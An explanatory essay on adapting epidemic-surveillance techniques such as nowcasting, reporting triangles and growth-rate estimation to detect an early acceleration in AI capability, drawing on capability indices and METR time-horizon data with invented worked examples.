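# Detecting an acceleration in AI growth early with methods from epidemic surveillance

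## What epidemic surveillance does, and why AI growth poses a similar problem

Epidemic surveillance is the routine collection and analysis of health data to find out how common a disease is and whether it is spreading. During an outbreak, health agencies work from case reports that arrive late, miss some patients and fluctuate from day to day. Epidemiologists have developed statistical methods for estimating growth despite these flaws.

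The data on whether artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to improve or spread faster than before have much the same faults as epidemic data. How much epidemic methods can help depends on the details, and the terms are easiest to learn from an outbreak.

### An outbreak in numbers

Suppose each person infected with an invented disease infects two others on average, exactly five days after catching it. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes, here two. The *generation interval* is the time between one infection and the infections it causes, here five days, though real intervals vary from person to person. *Incidence*, the number of new cases in a period, then doubles every five days, from 2 cases a day on day 0 to 4 on day 5, 8 on day 10 and 64 on day 25. Those five days are the *doubling time*. The *growth rate*, the proportional increase per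 unit of time, equals 0.693 divided by the doubling time, or about 0.14 a day. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, incidence follows a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

Estimating R requires the generation interval as well as the case counts, while estimating the growth rate requires only the counts. If cases double every five days, R is 2 when the generation interval is five days, but 4 when it is ten. R adds a threshold, since an outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. R also changes as people gain immunity or alter their behaviour. In *Behind the Model*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention therefore distinguishes R0, the value in a population where everyone can catch the disease and nobody has intervened, from Rt, the value at a given time.

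Suppose reports are also delayed, so that a quarter of each day's cases reach the health agency the same day, half within one day, four-fifths within two days, and all within three. The third column shows the figures the agency would have on the evening of day 25. All the numbers are invented.

| Day | Cases that occurred | Reports in hand on day 25 | Usual share in hand | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
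| 20 | 32 | 32 | 100% | 32 |
| 21 | 37 | 37 | 100% | 37 |
| 22 | 42 | 42 | 100% | 42 |
| 23 | 49 | 39 | 80% | 49 |
| 24 | 56 | 28 | 50% | 56 |
| 25 | 64 | 16 | 25% | 64 |

The reports peak on day 22 and then fall by more than half, although the outbreak never slowed. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, call this lack of recent reports "right truncation" and warn that recent infections will look too low unless analysts adjust for it. A *nowcast* makes this adjustment by estimating the present value of a series whose latest data are incomplete. The simplest kind divides each count by the share of cases usually reported by that point. If that share is 25%, 16 reports become an estimated 16 ÷ 0.25 = 64 cases. Epidemiologists calculate these shares from a reporting triangle, a table of past events by date and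 reporting delay.

This nowcast is exact only because the example leaves out chance. If each of the 64 cases has a one-in-four chance of being reported the same day, there could easily be 12 or 20 reports, which would give a nowcast of 48 or 80. Compared with 56 the day before, 48 would look like a decline and 80 like a sudden surge. The data give the least information about the newest day, which is the day most worth knowing about.

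Small numbers cause a similar problem at the start. The true rate doubles from 2 cases a day on day 0 to 4 on day 5. If cases occur independently, there is still more than a one in four chance that day 5 will have no more cases than day 0. Between days 20 and 25, when the rate doubles from 32 to 64, the chance is less than one in a thousand. Real infections come in clusters, which makes early counts even noisier.

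England's 2022 mpox outbreak had all these problems. Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023) report in *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* that cases dated by the patient's swab grew at about 0.3 a day in May, doubling in little more than two days. They think growing awareness had inflated that figure by bringing in a burst of cases at once. By the end of May the rate was about 0.05, a doubling time of two weeks. At the end of August, the raw data still gave a much lower growth rate for the latest few weeks than the nowcast did. When Overton and colleagues scored their models on swab dates, they left out the weeks before June, when an early estimate would have been most useful, because the daily counts were too low and too random. Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026), in *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number*, also cite a simulation study in which different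 ways of estimating R gave different results, particularly early in an outbreak.

### Late results and few models

Academic research on AI also has a long delay. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. That gap is about 1.3 times the one between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers do not give a test date, so the median relies on dates that Gringras and Salahshoor inferred. Among the 746 scored papers that did give one, the median gap was 3.52 points.

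For detecting an acceleration, the trend in that gap matters more than its size. The gap widens by about 4 points a year because the models in the literature improve more slowly than the best ones. A reader who judged AI by journal articles would therefore underestimate its rate of improvement as well as its level, much as the raw mpox counts understated recent growth. The scores that developers and independent testers publish when a model comes out are much more current, though even these take time to accumulate across benchmarks.

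Data points on AI growth are also scarce. The *frontier* is the best result achieved by any model up to a given date, so only a model that beats the record moves it. A year of records may well contain fewer data points than the invented outbreak's first week, which had about 22 cases, and better statistics can do little about that. Benchmarks may also be the wrong thing to count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that they may not reflect how far AI is taking over AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of real-time indicators for rapid capability gains among the gaps in the field.

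Waiting for more data until an acceleration is obvious on a chart uses up much of the time available to prepare, because the change starts small and compounds. Suppose some measure of AI doubles every six months, then suddenly begins to double every three (these numbers are also invented). After a month it is only 12% above the old trend, a gap that a noisy series could easily hide. After six months it is twice the old trend, and after a year it is four times.

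The acceleration that people fear most would come from AI doing AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to do all of the research would produce better AI, which would do the research better still. Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on whether these gains outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Forethought judges that they probably would, and that dramatically more capable systems could follow within months even with no new computing hardware. It also names two obstacles: a fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a 60% or greater chance that AI research will be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028. However, *When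 AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records that some observers see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. An alarm could be useful whichever view is right. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that faster progress could merit extra safety measures whatever its cause, since it would also raise other risks, such as cyberattacks and job losses.

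### Growing at all, or growing faster

Outbreak alarms are usually designed to detect whether R has risen above 1. Milando and colleagues give examples of questions that officials use R to answer, such as whether the flu season has started and whether a wave has peaked. Both depend on whether R is above or below 1. When R is exactly 1, incidence is flat whatever the generation interval, so a wrong guess about the interval does little harm near that threshold. Gostic and colleagues confirmed on simulated epidemics that the error from a wrong interval was small when R was near 1 and grew as R moved away from it.

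An alarm of that kind would be useless for AI, because AI is already growing and the alarm would sound constantly. A useful alarm would detect an *acceleration*, meaning a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, so only an upward bend counts as an acceleration, however steep the line is. There is no fixed threshold like 1 for detecting the bend, so the new growth rate has to be compared with the old one. Both rates are estimated from the same sparse data, and the errors in both affect the comparison.

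The closest parallel in epidemiology is a more transmissible variant that appears in an epidemic already on the rise. Suppose that on day 25 of the invented outbreak, 2 of the 64 daily cases belong to a variant with an R of 3. If we ignore immunity, the daily total ten days later is only 4% higher than it would have been without the variant. It is 13% higher after twenty days and 77% higher after forty. In the first twenty days, the growth rate of the total rises only from 0.14 to 0.15 a day, while the variant's share of cases rises from 3% to 14%. A laboratory that told the two strains apart would therefore have far clearer evidence than an agency that watched only the total.

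How well this carries over to AI depends on the measure. Total AI use is the sum of use across products, just as total cases are the sum across strains, so a fast-growing new product would raise the total's growth rate gradually. A capability frontier tracks only the best model, so a new kind of model has no effect on the frontier while it trails the old kind, but sets the frontier's slope as soon as it leads. Something like this may already have happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

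R is harder to apply to AI than the growth rate, which can be estimated without tracing transmission or knowing the generation interval. Forethought asks whether gains outrun diminishing returns, and that question has a threshold much like R = 1. But nobody can trace which improvements in AI led to which others, the way contact tracers link patients, and AI has no obvious generation interval.

### Direct applications so far

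Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied nowcasting to reports of harm from AI in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news reports. They estimated how long incidents take to appear in the database and scaled up the counts for recent months accordingly, as in the table above. They then tried to adjust for the amount of AI use and media attention, and looked for *change points*, dates when the trend changes.

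Abraham and colleagues could check the result for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. The database held 75 incidents from 2014 to early 2025, with a mean delay of 170 days. Its monthly counts barely tracked the state's collision record (a correlation of 0.12). When the researchers sorted the months of each series into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two series matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database reproduced two of the five change points in the official record. They concluded that such a pipeline is inadequate on its own and that experts have to interpret its output.

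This is a poor result, but nowcasting is probably not the main cause. Shifting the series by up to six months in either direction did not produce a significant correlation, so delay cannot explain the mismatch. News coverage depends on what is newsworthy. When Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, the incident series rose, while Cruise's own collisions in the state's record fell to almost zero. A nowcast only estimates reports that are still to come, so it cannot recover events that journalists never cover.

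In the second case, deepfakes, the adjusted series for 296 incidents broke upward in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. There is no official record of deepfakes to check this against. Abraham and colleagues also found the break by looking back over data that ran to September 2025, most of which was not available in the spring of 2022, so the result does not show how early an alarm could have sounded.

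Other work borrows different parts of epidemiology. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a raw count of incidents mixes together: how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm. The framework compares one period with another and does not include a nowcast. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) models AI-generated text as an infection that passes back and forth between training data and models, with an R0 between 1.10 and 6.63 depending on the scenario. Wang presents these values as illustrations, not measurements.

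Nobody appears to have published an epidemic-style nowcast of AI capability or AI use. Even for AI incidents, the work is at an early stage. In May 2026 Sean McGregor, one of Abraham's co-authors, was still proposing to "build some nowcasting measures" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, his slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Epoch AI's study of acceleration instead fitted several candidate curves to past scores and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting.

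## Choosing a measure and defining an acceleration on it

Epidemiologists can count cases once a health agency has defined what qualifies as one. AI capability has no such unit, so researchers have to build a scale before they can estimate a growth rate, and how they build it affects whether the same series of models appears to improve steadily or to accelerate. The two most important scales here are the ECI and the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 50% of the time.

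### Joining many benchmarks into one score

A single benchmark makes a poor yardstick over several years. Early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%, so it separates only the models in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised a way to compare models that never took the same tests, and Epoch AI uses it for the ECI. It rests on one equation:

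score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88% and a model two units below it scores 12%. A larger α makes the curve steeper, so scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrower range of capability.

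Models tested on two benchmarks link the benchmarks' scales. In an invented example where every slope is 1, model P scores 50% on an old benchmark whose difficulty we set at 0, so P's capability is also 0. Model Q scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts its capability at 2. Q scores 12% on a newer benchmark, so that benchmark must have a difficulty of 4. Model R is tested only on the newer benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 4. This puts R four units ahead of P, even though they were not tested on the same benchmark.

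Real scores never fit this neatly, and the slopes are unknown too. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. They fitted the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which reveal little about how the benchmarks compare. Adding the same amount to every C and every D changes none of the predictions, so they set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fitting did not use release dates, so this trend does not depend on an assumption about how fast AI improves.

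The equation assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The predictions still accounted for about four-fifths of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. An index that includes more coding tests will therefore favour models that are good at code, and its frontier may rise faster for that reason alone.

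Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the scores sit on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a large difference in capability barely changes the result. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. This is a problem because the hardest tests also best separate the leading models.

### Measuring models by the length of human tasks

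METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this process for the 228 tasks behind METR's chart until May 2026, most of which were software jobs. METR recruited software engineers to make timed attempts, usually about four per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempted the tasks several times, and a program marked the answers.

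The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's original formula is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted to that model. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which happens when log₂(t) = a/b. Suppose an invented model has a = 6 and b = 1, with t in minutes. Its horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. It has an 88% chance on a 16-minute task and a 12% chance on a 256-minute one, and its 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes. How long the model itself spends on a task does not enter the calculation.

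This is the same S-curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon replacing capability and the logarithm of the task's length replacing difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while Epoch AI infers it from the scores.

METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also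 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour horizon therefore applies to work that a program can check, not to all work.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

As horizons grow, METR needs longer tasks and has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR has often had to estimate human times instead of measuring them. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the larger set of tasks in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

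Estimates for the newest models can be very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a doubling time of about two months. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is barely above the older model's estimate, and growing from the lower end to the upper would take more than a year at one doubling every four months. An alarm triggered by this result alone would have been responding mostly to noise.

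The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable fits would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and could as much as double their 80% horizons.

Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the slope of the trend on a logarithmic chart would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave its hardest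 tasks to its strongest engineers. If it did, the human times for the long tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true trend is steeper than the published one.

New tasks can also change the slope. METR described its trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. When it enlarged the set in January, it did not re-estimate horizons for pre-2023 models, so it could not compare the old and new growth rates over the whole period. The tasks changed again in November. If the growth rate appears to change where the old and new figures are joined, the change in tasks is the first explanation to consider.

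### Converting one scale into the other

Some models have both an ECI-style score and a time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of these and used the others as a check. The two measures agreed well (R² = 0.85), and the conversion was

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with the horizon in minutes. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 gives exp(1.32), or 3.8 minutes, close to the 4 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian quote for it.

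Because C is in the exponent, equal steps in capability multiply the horizon by equal factors. The frontier gains 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55) = exp(2.03), or about 7.6. The growth rate is therefore 2.03 a year, and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 2.03 = 0.34 years, or about four months. Ho and colleagues write "around 5 months" in their main text but calculate four in a footnote. The ends of their confidence interval give doubling times of 5.0 and 3.4 months, and METR's latest figure of 3.6 months falls between them.

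The formula has a narrow range of use. It works on the paper's original scale, but Epoch AI has since renumbered the published index so that GPT-5 scores about 150. It is also based on models from 2025 and earlier, whose horizons reached only a few hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Research jobs inside a company are messier than METR's tasks, so much of that gap may come from the kind of work rather than the formula. Even so, a converted horizon is only an estimate. It also can't serve as an independent check on the ECI, because it would repeat any error in the ECI.

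### The same models on different scales

Suppose four record-setting models come out at equal intervals, with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The table shows them on four scales. The capability column uses the conversion above, and the last column shows their scores on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.35 and a slope of 5.

| Model | Horizon in hours | Horizon in log₂ hours | Capability C | Benchmark score |
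|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 2.35 | 50% |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2.54 | 72% |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 2.73 | 87% |
| Fourth | 8 | 3 | 2.91 | 94% |

Measured in hours, progress accelerates, with gains of 1, 2 and 4. Progress is steady in logarithms, where every gain is 1, and in capability, where every gain is about 0.19, but it slows down on the benchmark.

A little calculus gives the general rule. Let x be progress on one scale, and let y = g(x) be the same progress on another, where g always rises. The speed on the second scale is y′ = g′(x)x′, and the change in speed is

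y″ = g″(x)(x′)² + g′(x)x″

If progress on the first scale is steady, x″ is zero and the last term vanishes. The first term remains unless g is a straight line. An upward-curving g, such as the exponential that converts logarithms back into hours, turns steady progress into an acceleration, and a downward-curving g turns it into a slowdown. A claim that AI progress is accelerating is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

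Taking the logarithm is sensible for time horizons, as it is for case counts, and the slope then doesn't change if the human times are all off by the same factor. The ECI should be left untransformed because it already behaves like the logarithm of a horizon, and taking its logarithm would make steady progress look like a slowdown. Its zero is also arbitrary, which makes a percentage growth rate meaningless, so the rate of progress on the ECI has to be in points per year.

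### Does any scale have equal steps?

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that this kind of choice can only be a convention, because no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. The Celsius scale does have them, since one degree is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Lewis accepts that benchmarks usually rank models correctly, but he denies that they can show whether the step from one model to the next was larger than the step before it, which any claim of acceleration depends on.

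The ECI uses an S-curve to convert gains in benchmark scores into gains in capability. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 88% to 95%. The scores don't require those two gains to be equal, and other curves can fit the data about as well. Lewis grants that using a different curve wouldn't change the broad picture much. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Researchers also design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the benchmarks change as the models do.

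Time horizons have real units, but Lewis doubts that those units measure capability. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential growth in the horizon. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. This is a good argument against measuring progress in raw hours, but a weaker one against using a logarithmic scale.

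Nguyen and Fithian found a fault in the logarithmic scale too. In METR's data, tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved steadily would pass through the 2-to-30-minute range quickly and seem to accelerate. METR's published figures largely avoid this because METR's formula doesn't account for the similar difficulty of tasks in that range. Its estimates are almost identical to Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the models' underlying ability. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the old pattern, and the horizons of frontier models have now reached lengths at which almost nobody has checked.

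The best reply to Lewis is that detecting a change doesn't require a scale with equal intervals, only one that behaves the same way just before and just after the change. If real progress is x and the scale reports g(x), the measured speed is g′(x)x′. If real progress suddenly doubles its speed on 1 March and g is smooth, g′(x) is practically the same on 28 February as on 2 March, so the measured speed doubles too. A smooth distortion can make steady progress appear to speed up or slow down gradually, but it can't create a sudden change in speed.

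This reply is weaker in practice because there are so few data points at the frontier that a corner and a gentle bend may look alike for months. It is also weaker because g may itself have a corner where one set of tests gives way to another. Lewis suspects that such a corner explains the change in slope that both the ECI and time horizons show in 2024. Both scales rely on newer, multi-step tests at about that level, and he thinks those tests separate models more sharply. If he is right, the agreement between the two scales is much weaker evidence than it seems.

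To check whether a bend in the trend comes from the scale, an analyst can refit the scale using only the older tests, then only the newer ones, and see whether the bend remains. Comparing developers may also help. A fault in the scale should bend each developer's trend when its models reach a certain level of capability, while a real acceleration across the industry should bend all the trends at about the same date. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that is behind may adopt the leader's new methods late, so a real acceleration could also bend its trend later.

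A break that appears on several measures is more convincing the less those measures have in common. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, but those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and developers have put in special effort. The fourth, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The agreement among the first three is decent evidence of faster progress in coding and mathematics, and much weaker evidence about AI in general. Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad summary, since people care about money and jobs for their own sake.

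### What to fix in advance

An analyst who chooses the scale, dates and models after looking at the data can nearly always find an acceleration. The analyst therefore has to make those choices, and decide how large a change would count as an acceleration, before looking at the data.

The definition of the scale should specify the success rate, the set of tasks and the fitting method. "AI capability" is too vague, and even "time horizon" leaves all three open. Other fitting methods move the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions, so switching methods partway through the series could create a bend. If the tasks have to change, the analyst should run some older models on the new tasks before joining the two series.

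The choice of baseline period can determine whether growth appears to have accelerated. METR's original series, covering 2019 to 2025, doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time on the chart that the November update replaced. The current doubling time of 3.6 months represents a 94% rise in the growth rate from the seven-month baseline, but only an 11% rise from the four-month one, which could easily be noise. The baseline should also end before monitoring begins, because a baseline that keeps moving forward gradually includes the acceleration, making it harder to detect.

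The size of the change is best stated as a growth rate, because doubling times are misleading. Cutting the doubling time by a month raises the growth rate by 17% if the doubling time started at seven months, but by 50% if it started at three. A threshold should be large enough to affect somebody's decisions, not just large enough to detect statistically.

The last choice is which models count. A frontier of public models can stay flat while a developer holds back a better one. An index that covers one company, such as Anthropic's version of the ECI, can change slope when the industry's frontier does not. Many models have several effort settings, so the rule should specify which one to use. Ho and colleagues' list, for example, gives GPT-5 and o3 at their high settings. The rule should also specify what happens when results are late or missing. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons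 of Frontier AI Models* that it may not have measurements for some time after a release, and may skip some releases entirely.

A made-up example shows what a complete definition could include. From January 2027, an acceleration is a growth rate in the 50% time horizon that is at least 1.5 times the average for 2025 and 2026. The definition covers only public models that set a record on METR's November 2026 tasks, each tested at its highest effort setting and dated by its release. If the average doubling time were four months, the threshold would be a doubling time of two months and 20 days.

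## Correcting recent data for results not yet reported

A new AI model can be on sale for weeks before anyone publishes its score, so the latest part of a capability series is incomplete. Epidemiologists use a reporting triangle to correct for late reports. The example below adapts that method to AI, using invented numbers.

### Building and completing the triangle

Suppose that at the end of April an analyst counts the models that score above a fixed level on a benchmark. Each row of the table covers models released in one month, and the columns show how long their scores took to appear.

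| Release month | Same month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | In hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| December | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| January | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| February | 9 | 7 | 4 | – | 20 |
| March | 10 | 7 | – | – | 17 |
| April | 10 | – | – | – | 10 |

The blanks are results that can't exist yet, such as a score for an April model that will come out in May.

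The analyst first estimates the delays from the three complete months, which had 60 models in total. Scores arrived in the month of release for 24 models, a month later for 18, after two months for 12 and after three for 6. The analyst can therefore expect to have 40% of results by the end of the release month, 70% a month later, 90% after two months and 100% after three.

The second step is to divide each month's count by the share expected so far.

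| Release month | In hand | Share expected | Corrected total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 100% | 20 | complete |
| February | 20 | 90% | 22 | 20 to 26 |
| March | 17 | 70% | 24 | 19 to 32 |
| April | 10 | 40% | 25 | 15 to 41 |

The raw counts halve between February and April, but the corrected counts rise. The same shares can be used to estimate how many results will be reported in each later month. If April's total is 25, about 7.5 more results should arrive in May, 5 in June and 2.5 in July.

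The intervals assume that each result arrives independently of the others. Each interval contains every true total that could easily have produced the number of results reported so far. April's total could be 15, a quarter below January's, or 41, about twice January's. The correction removes a false decline but doesn't establish a rise, because even if April's total were 20, the same as January's, there would be about a one in four chance of having ten or more results by now.

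Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 40% as exact. It comes from only 60 models, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 28% to 52%. That uncertainty alone means the central estimate for April could be as high as 36 (if the share is 28%) or as low as 19 (if it is 52%).

The newest months can only contribute short delays so far, so including them without a correction overstates the share of results that come out in the month of release. In the first table, 53 of all 107 results, or 50%, came out in that month. Using that share would put April's corrected total at 20, and the rise would disappear. Overton and colleagues allowed for this bias in the mpox outbreak by dividing the probability of each observed delay by the probability that a case from that date would have reached the database by the time of the analysis. In a triangle, the analyst can instead compare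 neighbouring columns using only the rows where both are filled. Here that gives a same-month share of 40.4%, almost the same as the share from the complete months alone.

### Estimating the error from past nowcasts

*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for this procedure. The arithmetic comes from insurers, who use it to estimate claims that customers have yet to file. The main addition is a measure of error that doesn't assume that reports are independent. For each of a series of past dates, the software makes a nowcast using only the data reported by then and compares it with the count that eventually came in. It uses the size of those errors to set the width of the new interval.

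This correction requires a lot of past data. By default, the software uses a period three times as long as the longest delay. It uses half of that period to estimate the delays and the other half to measure the errors. If delays in an AI series ran up to three months, the software would need nine months of data, and testers would have to work in roughly the same way throughout.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on German COVID-19 hospital admissions from November 2021 to April 2022. Its 95% intervals contained the final figure 96% of the time, and its 50% intervals 55% of the time. They also tried it on norovirus cases in England, where laboratories had not yet reported about a fifth of a week's samples by the end of that week. They scored each method with a penalty for missing the true count and for giving needlessly wide intervals. Repeating the previous week's figures led to more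 than twice the new method's penalty. A more elaborate model from the UK Health Security Agency had a penalty 35% lower than the new method's.

### Smoothing over time

The method above estimates each month separately. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) added the assumption that the number of cases this week is related to the number last week, because people catch infections from earlier cases. Its model estimates the delays and the week-to-week changes together. The estimate for a week with few reports then relies more on the neighbouring weeks.

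Smoothing helped most where early reports were scarce. In Puerto Rico, only about 4% of dengue cases entered the records in the week the patient fell ill. An established method without smoothing could not produce an estimate in 45% of the 989 weeks, because it had no early reports to scale up. In the other weeks, its typical error relative to the true count was 1.24, compared with 0.46 for the smoothed method. For flu-like illness in the United States, where 82% of reports arrived in the same week, smoothing made the central estimates slightly worse. The smoothed method's intervals were conservative and always contained the true count, while the established method's were so narrow that they never did.

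The number of strong AI models released in one month is some guide to the next month's number, even though models do not infect one another. An analyst can therefore use earlier months to smooth the latest estimate, but smoothing can hide the sudden change an alarm is meant to detect. Suppose earlier months lead the analyst to expect 24 models in April, with a standard deviation of 3, and the ten results reported so far give an estimate of 25, with a standard deviation of 6. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared standard deviation gives 24.2, with a smaller standard deviation of 2.7. Now suppose the true number had jumped to 40, with 16 results reported so far. Those results alone would give an estimate of 40, with a standard deviation of about 8, but the combined estimate would be 26. McGough and colleagues' software estimates how much smoothing to apply from how much the series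 has varied before, which is little help if the series has never jumped.

New York City's health department used this software during its first wave of COVID-19. Greene, McGough and colleagues (2021) checked the results afterwards in *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* and found that the 95% intervals had contained the true daily count on only 16% of days. The default setting assumed a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of a count equals its mean, but the real variance was typically almost 100 times the mean. The department had also estimated delays from the previous three weeks, when testing was changing quickly. With a two-week window and a negative binomial distribution, which allows for extra variance, the intervals would have contained the true count on 81% of days, and the average error would have fallen from 544 cases a day to 306. The change of distribution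 accounted for most of the improvement in the intervals, and the shorter window accounted for most of the reduction in error.

AI results also come in clusters. METR added GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Claude Opus 4.1 to its time-horizon page on the same day, 6 August 2025. If clustering quadrupled the variance in the invented example, April's interval would be about twice as wide, and the estimate would be almost useless.

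Another difficulty is that the delays change over time. Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, let the delay pattern shift every two weeks. More than half of their patients' records also lacked a valid date for the start of symptoms, so they had to estimate those dates before they could use the corrected counts to estimate R. During the mpox outbreak, English laboratories added a day of processing from 30 June 2022. Overton and colleagues learned of this from the people who handled the data, and added a day to the older records to match.

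An unnoticed change of this kind could easily look like an acceleration. In the invented example, testers might have scored April's 20 models faster than usual, so that half the results, ten, were in by the end of the month. The nowcast would still divide ten by 40% and give an estimate of 25 models instead of 20.

### How long AI results take

A company may use a model internally before releasing it, testers need time to score it after release, and they may later revise the score. These delays have different causes and need different corrections, so an analyst has to track them separately.

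#### From internal use to release

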